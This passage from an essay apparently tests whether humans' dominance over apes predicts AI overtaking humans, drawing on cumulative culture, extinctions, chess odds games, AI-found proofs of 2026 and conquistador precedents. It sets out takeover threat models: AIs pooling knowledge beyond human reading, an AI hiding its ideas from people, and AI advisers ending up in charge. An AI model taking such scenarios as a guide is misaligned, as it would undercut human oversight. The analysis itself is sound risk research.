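The main rival explanation is cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits, adds to and passes on. Its best-known defender is the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who set it out in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). On this account, a person alone isn't very capable, and someone who can shoot a bow or do long division has usually learned it from others. Humans stand out because they copy each other accurately enough for discoveries to outlast the people who made them.

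*Limits to Learning*, an online essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, gives the example of Arctic expeditions whose members starved because they lacked Inuit skills such as building igloos, hunting the local animals and making suitable clothes. Their brains were as good as anyone's, and many of them had no doubt had an expensive education, but it had not taught them these skills.

The two explanations predict different results for young children. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, a child should beat an ape by about the same margin on every kind of task. If humans are specialists in learning from others, a child too young for school should be ahead mainly on social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of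 Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half.

All of them took the same 16 tests, which lasted three to five hours in total, spread over several days. In the physical tests they had to keep track of a hidden reward as its position changed, judge which of two amounts was larger, or reach something with a stick. In the social tests they had to follow a person's gaze, work out what somebody was trying to do, or solve a problem after watching somebody else solve it. These are some of the scores:

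| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Grasping what someone meant to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and chimpanzees scored equally on the physical tests, and the chimpanzees were much better at using the stick. The largest difference by far was in learning by watching, the skill the culture account most depends on, where the children did better.

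The experiment has some problems. People designed and ran the tests, so the children were watching their own species and the apes were not. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that this mattered. They also concede that the children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tests of cause and effect. Humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Monkeys may really be that clever, or the tests may miss real differences in ability, in which case the tie between children and chimpanzees means less.

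Age is a bigger problem for using the result against premise 1. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them. The tie shows that humans start with roughly an ape's grasp of the physical world, but not that they would stay at that level without teaching. An adult human might be far better than a chimpanzee at physical reasoning even without culture, and nobody can test this because it would mean raising a child without human company. However, it is hard to explain by general intelligence alone why two-year-olds are already so far ahead of chimpanzees at copying when they are no better at using a stick.

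### The dispute over Tasmania

If human power depends on shared knowledge, people who lose contact with others should lose some of that power, even though their brains stay the same. Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that this happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left their descendants on an island some 200 kilometres south of the mainland.

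When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Across the strait, Aboriginal Australians had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. Archaeology suggests that the Tasmanians once had more tools. At a site called Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared altogether about 3,500 years ago. Some of them were probably used to make warm clothing, and by the time Europeans came, Tasmanians relied on loose wallaby skins and grease to protect them from the cool climate.

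Henrich explains the loss with a simple model. Everyone in each new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies fall short, typically by an amount α, but they vary by luck and experiment, and β measures how widely. The more people try, the better the luckiest attempt will be, and in the next generation everyone copies that one. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

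−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Skill grows if this is positive and decays if it is negative. The break-even number of learners is e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577).

If α is five times β for an easy skill, about 83 learners are enough to maintain it. If α is eight times β for a harder skill, it takes about 1,700. A group of 1,000 people who lost contact with everyone else would keep the easy skill but lose the harder one over many generations, even if none of them were less intelligent than their ancestors.

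In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticised both the model and the evidence. They argued that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the best craftsman. In simulations where people learned only from a parent, or copied whatever was most common, group size had no effect on skill. They also objected that a group can make up for lost talent by practising more, and that a group that gets worse at fishing with nets might trade for food or catch fewer fish instead of giving up nets for something simpler.

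Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original model had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, and their parents otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by p. Skill then grows or decays more slowly, but the break-even number of learners stays the same. Group size stops mattering only if p is exactly zero, the case the critics simulated. This seems a good answer on the mathematics, but it doesn't settle whether people in small societies ever seek out the best teacher. On that question, Henrich and colleagues point out that Aka foragers in central Africa learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

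The evidence from actual societies is harder to interpret. Vaesen and colleagues cite studies of hunter-gatherers that found no link between the size of a population and the complexity of its tools. Henrich and colleagues answer that these studies counted the wrong people, because a small band that trades and marries with its neighbours is part of a much larger pool of learners, and only the size of that pool matters. They may be right, but the size of the pool is hard to measure, which makes their theory harder to refute. The result may also depend on how complexity is defined. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population size matters much less if complexity means how far the parts of a tool depend on one another rather than how hard the tool is to copy.

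The Tasmanian evidence is also disputed. The islanders seemed to have given up fishing about 3,800 years ago, but Henrich acknowledges that the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals rather than from fishing. He says that his argument doesn't depend on the fish. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review that goes further. According to the review, Tasmanians did lose simple bone tools, but their technology didn't decline overall, because they went on to make more complex things, such as canoes. Tasmania is therefore a plausible example of people losing technology without losing intelligence, but it isn't enough to support the culture account on its own.

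Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of missing evidence, but they are rather artificial. Henrich and colleagues cite one that Maxime Derex and three colleagues published in *Nature* in 2013. Groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people played a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net, and could learn from others in their group. The larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their designs more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

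The paper-plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found the opposite. Each person made a plane after learning from one, two or four earlier participants. Those with more people to learn from had better planes to copy, but among these groups, flight distances improved over the generations only for those who learned from one person. People working alone improved about as much. Participants probably could not keep several planes in mind at once, so they could not pick out the best features. Both experiments were far smaller than a real society. Together they suggest that more teachers help only if learners can tell whose work is worth copying, as Henrich's model assumes they can.

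### When newcomers replaced the residents

Human dominance would not be a sample of one if biology offered many other examples of more intelligent species replacing less intelligent ones. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes an example from Hans Moravec, who claims that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". Moravec says northern mammals displaced South America's marsupials within a few thousand years, although their metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems were only slightly better. If he is right, a small advantage led to near-total replacement, which would be useful evidence for anyone worried about AI.

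Later fossil research counts against this account. Almost half of South America's living mammals descend from northern immigrants, while only about a tenth of North America's have southern ancestors. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry*, used around 20,000 fossil records to explain the difference. They found that a great many native South American mammals had died out, largely before the main period of migration, so few were left to go north. They also considered whether more northern species had moved, had moved at a higher rate, or had branched into more new species after arriving, but none of these explained the difference.

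Nobody knows exactly what killed the southern mammals. In Azar (2020), *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*, Carrillo suggests possible causes including a cooler and drier climate, new predators and new diseases. He says that calling them less competitive was an oversimplification. Most of the fossils come from the far south of the continent, so the tropics may have been different. According to The Conversation's *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin*, the northern carnivores moved into vacant territory and probably never met the marsupial predators, which used to be the prime example of southern mammals being outcompeted.

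Larger brains may still have played a role. In the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute's *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals when Americas collided evident today*, Carrillo's co-author Søren Faurby suspects that northern carnivores did kill off many of the southern plant-eaters, perhaps because they had more specialised teeth or larger brains. But this is one suspicion among several, and specialised teeth would explain the killing just as well as larger brains. Moravec's example no longer shows that a slightly superior competitor displaces all its rivals.

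The Neanderthals seem a closer match for premise 1, and Nick Bostrom and Mark Bailey both use them as an example of it. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe, and a natural explanation is that the newcomers were cleverer. In the 2019 paper *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Krist Vaesen and three colleagues asked whether any such difference was necessary. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals with the same abilities as modern humans and no rivals.

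The simulated Neanderthals faced three dangers that threaten any small population. Inbreeding harmed children's health. People who lived far apart had trouble finding mates, a problem biologists call an Allee effect. Chance alone could produce a run of bad years or too many births of one sex. Together, these dangers could drive populations of every size in the study to extinction within 10,000 years.

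Small group size may not fully explain the Neanderthals' extinction. They had lived in small groups for several hundred thousand years, and it would be quite a coincidence if they died out by chance just as modern humans arrived. Vaesen and his colleagues allow that modern humans may have contributed, for example by splitting up Neanderthal groups and making mates even harder to find. That would still worry anyone who fears being in the Neanderthals' place. But it would show that newcomers can displace residents without being more intelligent, so it doesn't support the claim that intelligence decides which species prevails.

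Newcomers of ordinary kinds are far more common, because people carry plants and animals around the world all the time. In its 2023 assessment of invasive species, IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, counted more than 37,000 species that people had introduced to new places, and found evidence of harm from more than 3,500 of them, a little under one in ten. Those harmful species played a major part in 60% of recorded extinctions. Intelligence has little to do with the damage, since a fungus, a mussel or a vine can ruin an ecosystem if it multiplies quickly and nothing there can eat it. If these cases are relevant to AI, they suggest that we should worry about rapid copying at least as much as about intelligence.

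### Culture needs clever learners

Defenders of premise 1 can reasonably reply that culture depends on cognitive abilities too. Chimpanzees do teach each other some things, but no amount of contact with people has made one literate. The test scores for learning by watching show why, since 86% against 10% is a large difference between individual minds. *Limits to Learning* goes too far when it calls the difference in individual intelligence between the two species "small to none". It would be fairer to say that humans are much better at a particular kind of thinking, which matters more than anything a chimpanzee does well.

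The culture account therefore changes premise 1 without refuting it. The broad version, in which cleverer animals control less clever ones, is false, as the chimpanzees and mice show. But the account is compatible with a narrower version, in which a species that accumulates knowledge will come to control those that can't. We should then ask how well AIs learn from each other, and there are reasons to expect them to do it better than people. Copying an AI avoids the 20 to 30 years it takes to train a human expert. One commenter on the forum post notes that an AI can also draw on every field at once, whereas a human discovery may go unnoticed in other fields for decades.

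Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If AIs can copy a skill exactly, α falls to zero and skill grows in a group of any size. For the harder skill in the earlier example, exact copying would help more than having a thousand times as many learners, because it would remove a loss of 8β per generation, while the extra learners would add only 6.9β. The generations could also be far shorter than human ones. However, progress in the model comes from variation. A million copies of one AI may all try much the same thing, in which case β would be small and a million attempts would produce little more progress than a few.

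AIs could be better than humans at sharing knowledge without having an advantage as large as the one humans have over chimpanzees. The forum post tentatively suggests that the big step was from hardly accumulating knowledge to accumulating it at all, and some defenders of the culture account think such a step can happen only once.

### What each account predicts about AI

If individual intelligence explains human dominance, the danger is the single most capable AI. One copy in one laboratory could be enough to cause a catastrophe if it were far enough ahead of everyone outside.

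A lone clever system matters much less if culture explains human dominance. *Limits to Learning* argues that no individual can get far ahead of its culture, because knowledge comes mostly from trying things and failing, and one individual can't try very much. Readers can test their intuitions by choosing between an IQ of 200 and immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years. The obvious counterexample, the program AlphaGo Zero, surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go in days because it could play itself as many times as necessary. The essay concludes that an AI could not practise taking over the world this way, and would have to fail conspicuously before it succeeded.

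This is reassuring up to a point. The uneven abilities of current models fit it quite well, since the models are strongest where a computer can check their practice attempts. But unlike a child raised by chimpanzees, an AI trained on most of what people have written doesn't start from nothing. Parts of a takeover might also involve little besides programming and persuasion, which an AI can practise in simulation or in ordinary use. And a successful AI is unlikely to stay alone for long, because its owner can make money by running another million copies.

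The culture account is at least as alarming as the intelligence account when applied to a large population of AIs that pool what they learn. No single AI would have to be superintelligent. The danger would depend on how many AIs there were, how varied their attempts were, how accurately they passed on the results and how long they remembered them. Limiting each model's ability would not address most of these factors, but a rule against shared long-term memory might help a lot.

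Unlike gorillas, people could also learn from a culture they did not create. A mathematician, for example, can study and build on a proof that an AI found. This works only while AIs record their discoveries in a form people can follow and at a rate people can keep up with. If AIs exchanged knowledge directly as numbers, or produced it far faster than anyone could read it, people could end up knowing about as little of AI culture as gorillas know of human culture, even if no single AI was much cleverer than a person.

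## Whether AI could surpass humans as far as humans surpass apes

The species comparison holds only if AI gets about as far ahead of people as people are ahead of apes. Many people who expect this imagine a single scale of intelligence for all minds. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for general readers, puts flatworms at 10 on such a scale, rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the "village idiot" at 90, an average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. On this view, the scale doesn't end at 100, and AI could go far beyond it.

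The numbers are only illustrative, but their spacing is based on evolutionary history. Evolution took about 50 million years, and redesigned several brain structures, to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees. It then took only about five million years and minor changes to get from chimpanzees to humans. The gap between Einstein and other people is ordinary human variation and required no further evolution. If AI started level with rats and gained two points a year, it would take 30 years to reach the village idiot and only five more to reach Einstein. Nineteen years after matching the average person, it would be as far above that person as that person is above a chimpanzee.

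The spacing reflects how long evolution took, though, which may have little to do with how much more a mind can do or how hard it is for engineers to build. The same FAQ offers a test case in the board game Go. In 1997 the best program needed a large head start to beat an 11-year-old, and no program beat the champion Lee Sedol until March 2016. Six months before that, no program had ever beaten a professional in an even game. So the gap between professionals and champions was small, as the scale predicts, but programs took almost two decades to cross the whole human range.

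### One scale or many

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that there is no single scale of intelligence. He says that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and that a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expects many kinds of artificial mind, each better than people at some things and none better at everything, because engineers who improve one skill have to give up some of another.

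Carlsmith's comparison of a mansion with a shack already answers the charge of meaninglessness. Chimpanzees beat people on some tests of working memory, yet humans clearly control chimpanzees. The claim about trade-offs is more interesting because, if true, it would limit what engineers can build. But it looks much weaker now that the same general-purpose models write software and prove theorems. Even if Kelly were right about single minds, a company could run a thousand specialised AIs together, and people would have to deal with their combined abilities.

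Kelly also asks of the limit of intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" We can't rule this out for every skill, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped increasing human intelligence exactly at the maximum. It may have stopped earlier because, as the FAQ suggests, larger heads could no longer fit through the birth canal.

### Steps that nobody can take twice

The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, allows that AI may become more capable than people but denies that this would repeat the gap between people and chimpanzees. His argument has four premises:

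1. Modern humans are so much more powerful than chimpanzees because of two abilities: symbolic language, and technology that builds on earlier technology.
2. Chimpanzees have neither, so humans went from nothing to something in both.
3. Nobody can take such a step twice, because someone who already has an ability can only improve it.
4. Humans already have both.

He means, for example, that chimpanzees have no physics, while people can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a superintelligence could only make those predictions slightly better. Likewise, biologists have already discovered evolution by natural selection, and a superintelligence couldn't discover it again. In technology, a chimpanzee gets no energy beyond what it digests, while humanity harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. An AI civilisation could harvest more, but humanity already increases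 its harvest every year on its own.

The first premise fits the evidence for cumulative culture well. The second is harder to defend, because it depends on what we count as nothing. Humanity uses roughly 600 quintillion joules a year, or about 2,300 watts per person, and a human body gets about 100 watts from food. If we take food as the starting point, energy use per person has grown about 23-fold, and there is no obvious reason AIs could not manage another increase of that size.

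Vinding also says that most of the leap happened between early and modern humans, who had much the same brains, and that it was gradual and is still accelerating. He uses this to argue that culture mattered as much as biology, but it also makes the leap look less like a single step. People who already had language and tools kept improving them until their descendants were enormously more powerful than they had been. Further improvement could open a gap that wide again.

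Vinding's third premise is true of language and technology, but AIs might gain other abilities that humans lack entirely. A person can't copy a skill from one brain into another, merge memories with a colleague, or try out an edited version of their own mind and keep it if it works better. Companies already copy trained models, and could do versions of the other two. Vinding would have to show that no such ability could matter as much as language did, but he doesn't discuss these abilities.

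### Understanding in principle and in time

The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Vinding, disputes the common claim that advanced AI would be incomprehensible to humans, as humans are to animals. Responding to a version about goldfish, he says that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because people are far ahead of them. People can think abstractly and have sciences of how minds work, so they should be able to understand a good deal about minds much more capable than their own.

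The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, tests this on an extreme case, the Matrioshka brain, which is a hypothetical computer built around a star. Naam can calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime, and he knows it would have to wait years for messages from another such brain because nothing travels faster than light. He can also use game theory to predict that its parts would compete for resources.

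This is more than a chimpanzee knows about a parliament, but it is too general to predict what a Matrioshka brain would do next. People who had to deal with one would want to know that. Similarly, I may know that my chess opponent obeys the laws of physics and wants to win without knowing what she will play next.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that humans are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. His argument draws on the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the steps of any program. Other minds could therefore be faster and have more memory than people, but they could not understand anything that people in principle cannot. If Deutsch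 is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is impossible, and AI could surpass humans only through speed, memory and numbers.

Some philosophers would object that following the steps of a program is not the same as understanding it. But even if people could understand any program "given enough time and memory", they might not have enough of either. Kelly makes this point about time when arguing against the hope of running human-like minds on silicon. He writes that computers are equivalent only if we ignore time, which in the real world often makes a "life-or-death difference". If people needed forty years of study to understand a rival's plan, they would be no safer than if they could never understand it.

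Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* suggests another reply to Vinding. It includes AIs learning from one another, as humans do in producing culture, as one route to superintelligence. AIs can't invent culture a second time, but they might surpass people at learning from others by more than people surpass chimpanzees, since a copy of an AI starts with everything the original knew. Nobody knows how to compare the two gaps, and a copied AI still has to learn more slowly from AIs that were trained differently. Even so, Vinding can't assume that the gap between AIs and people is the smaller one just because both have some culture.

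### A ceiling in chess

Vinding uses chess to attack the picture of a single scale. The Elo system gives each chess player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts their results. If the weaker player is d points behind, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as one and a draw as half. With equal ratings the score is a half, and at 400 points behind it is one in eleven.

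In chess, an early beginner has a rating of around 300, an "Expert" has 2000 to 2199, and Magnus Carlsen's 2882 is the highest any human has reached. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would have about 3600. The best human is more than 2,500 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the estimated maximum. The FAQ's scale instead puts all humans close together, with most of the range above them. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and needed about a million times more computing power to do it.

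This is good evidence that people differ from each other by more than the scale suggests, at least in chess. But a 700-point lead would still be enough to win a contest for control of the planet. For a gap of that size, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the weaker player's expected score is 1/57, or about 1.7%. (Vinding puts it at around 1.5%.) Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against the perfect machine, and those might come from three draws and no wins.

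The ceiling also reflects the nature of chess more than any limit on intelligence. An adult who knows noughts and crosses can draw with any machine, because the game is too simple for extra skill to matter. Chess is far more complex, but both sides start with equal forces, and strong engines draw many of their games with each other. Elo ratings depend only on results, so a much more skilled engine would gain no points on its rival unless it turned some of those draws into wins.

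Research and business don't have fixed rules as chess does. An engineer can invent a new weapon, for example, and nobody knows how good it is possible to be at that. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game which doesn't represent all the relevant abilities. We should probably conclude from chess that some tasks have a ceiling not far above the best humans, and that we'd have to find out which ones.

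### Playing without a rook

An AI that tried to take control would start at a disadvantage, since people control the factories and armies. The FAQ acknowledges that a lone human among lions, with nothing to make tools from, would be torn to pieces, but argues that a superintelligence would have all of human civilisation around it to exploit. It is hard to test in general whether skill can make up for missing resources, but chess players have tested this in their game.

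Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs versions of the chess engine Leela that play with pieces missing. On 29 November 2025, Leela played a group of strong players in Jerusalem, mostly without one of its rooks. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) says that for decades everyone had thought an extra rook was obviously enough for a master to win. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money as an incentive. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen games at once. It won 18 of the 31 games it played without a rook, drew eight and lost five.

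The table also includes results from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. The results against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and the last row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Engine plays without | Opponents | Time | Score, engine to human |
|---|---|---|---|
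| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes | 22 to 9 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes | 44.5 to 14.5 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14 to 2 |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes | 9.5 to 4.5 |
| Its queen (human without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes | 14 to 20 |

Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating of over 2700, was the only player to come out ahead at queen-for-knight odds, though several other grandmasters tried.

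So skill can make up for a surprisingly large loss of material, but how much depends heavily on conditions such as the time allowed. Kaufman estimates that at rook odds, strong humans play about 600 rating points better in slow chess than in blitz. He thinks a player rated about 2400, a typical international master, would break even with Leela at rook odds in a slow game.

Simple positions also help the human. In Jerusalem, Leela kept the board complicated until its opponents overlooked something. Everyone who beat it at rook odds played with an accuracy of at least 97%, measured by another engine, and some players lost with more than 90%. The humans who won did so by simplifying into endgames they could win. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* includes the experience of an amateur who finally won, after several attempts, when Leela started without its bishops and knights. The amateur exchanged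 pieces whenever possible, until the engine had so few moves left that it was easy to check each one for danger.

If this carries over to conflicts with AI, people should want plenty of time to respond and systems simple enough to check. But the comparison is loose. These bots had played over a million games by December 2025, mostly at large odds, and an AI could not practise taking over the world that many times, which favours the humans. However, people facing a hostile AI might not know its resources or intentions, whereas a chess player can see every piece and knows that a game is in progress.

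### Limits on any mind

Some things are beyond any intelligence, however great. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that nobody can predict it for long. AI Impacts has studied how far this limits what a superintelligence could foresee, using pinball as an example. Suppose that each bounce multiplies any error about the ball's position by five. If e is the error at the start, and E is the error at which the forecast becomes useless, the forecast lasts for

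ln(E/e) / ln 5

bounces. Someone who knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, would be wrong by a centimetre after 12 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately would add only about four more.

A superintelligence therefore couldn't foresee everything, and a takeover plan that required it to predict a long chain of events would probably fail. But steering a chaotic system depends more on quick reactions than on long forecasts, and machines are good at reacting quickly. A good pinball player, for example, watches the ball and hits it when it comes near the flipper, without predicting its next twelve bounces.

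Kelly sees the need for experiments as the main limit on what greater intelligence could achieve. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody can make a cell's metabolism run faster to get results sooner. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real process only because they leave something out, so somebody still has to check them against reality.

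This is mostly right, and Amdahl's law shows how much a little unavoidable waiting can limit the overall speedup. But Kelly overstates the point about particles, because a better thinker can learn more from existing data. Astronomers had known for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory before Einstein explained why in 1915. An AI might find many such explanations in published results.

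It would also need chips, electricity and raw materials, which it would have to buy, steal or persuade people to provide. Limits of this kind make an all-powerful AI impossible, but premise 2 doesn't require one. Humans overtook the other apes despite the same kind of limits, such as having to wait for their crops to grow and being unable to predict the weather a month ahead.

### What people made of AI's proofs in 2026

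Until recently, there was little evidence about whether people could follow a superior mind's reasoning. In 2026, AI produced a great deal of mathematics that no human had found, and mathematicians began trying to understand it.

The most encouraging case is an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, such as length. For example, it could show how to join a group of towns with the least cable. Computer scientists had looked for decades for a method that always finds a minimum spanning tree in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026).

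According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the work carefully and made the treatment simpler and clearer. So people could follow an idea that had escaped human experts for decades, and could improve its explanation. This is what Hanson and Deutsch would predict, and no chimpanzee has done anything like it with a human discovery.

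The 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October were much harder to follow. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called one of its constructions "some alien craziness". Aaronson also quotes her as saying there was a lot to learn "from the aliens".

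Some of this difficulty came from bad writing. Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations, and of claims scattered across the paper that the AI had to piece together for her. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quotes a commentator who expects people to eventually produce enlightening versions of the proofs. The commentator also reports that Claude produced a better-written version of the Unique Games proof when someone asked for one. Human experts had already worked through another AI proof, of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, when Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

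AI's ideas are also sometimes familiar. In August OpenAI published a new lower bound on the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent, a quantity related to the determinant of a matrix. Two commenters on Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* recognised its methods as classical, and one of them was disappointed to learn no new ideas from it. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a much stronger result about the permanent. Aaronson noticed that both proofs ended with diagonalisation, which he called "the oldest trick in the book".

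The best evidence for the other side is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found the proof with Claude. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs by the day after the announcement. But McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

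The written proof is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Someone who read ten pages every working day would need 24 years to finish it. Deutsch can fairly say that humans could understand all of it in principle, but that wouldn't help anyone who needed to understand it this year. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary, so it may contain a much shorter proof. People could take a long time to find that proof unless an AI does it for them.

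Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so this one shouldn't be called a proof. That may well matter to mathematicians, but it matters less for premise 2, because an AI can use a result whether or not anyone else understands it. For example, an algorithm runs just as fast for someone who can't follow the proof that it works.

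People can also keep up with AI more easily in mathematics than in most fields. They had stated the Riemann hypothesis themselves, in 1859, and they could trust the answer without understanding it because a program checked each step. No such program can certify that an AI's business plan is harmless, so people would have to understand the plan or see what happened when somebody carried it out.

The three researchers who wrote the spanning-tree paper also had the AI's ideas in front of them and as much time as they wanted. An AI in conflict with people would have good reason to hide its ideas and give them little time. The researchers' success does show that people are more like members of a slower society than like gorillas.

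## What happened when unequal human societies met

The civilisation comparison is persuasive mainly because of the Spanish conquests in America, where a few hundred men seem to have brought down empires of several million people. If a modest lead was enough for the Spanish, it might be enough for AI. The best-known version of this argument is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020). He was responding to the view that an AI could take over only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined.

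### Three small armies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, was an island city of more than 200,000 people. Cortés entered it as a guest of the emperor, Moctezuma, and later took him hostage. In 1520 he had to hurry back to the coast to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own, sent to arrest him because his expedition was illegal. The city's people then rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out at night with heavy losses. They returned in May 1521 with reinforcements and local allies, and took the city after a siege.

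Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was larger than the Aztec one, but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, then ambushed and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, at their first meeting. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months before killing him, then took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals.

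The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, helped the king of Portugal devise a plan in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513. This slightly overstates his success, because his attack on Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, failed that year. But he had taken Goa and Malacca without a plague weakening his opponents.

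Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about the place it is invading, and wastes effort on quarrels among its leaders. Its technology and its skill in strategy and diplomacy must be better than its opponents', but "not that much better".

Kokotajlo doesn't think equipment alone explains the results. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his weapons, given them everything he had and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders from overseas.

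In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". An invader doesn't have to beat everyone at once, since each victory brings allies for the next battle. He therefore suggested that an AI takeover might look like a conflict between groups of people, in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge.

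### The armies beside Cortés

By the final siege, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, according to the estimates Kokotajlo gives, between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about the same size.

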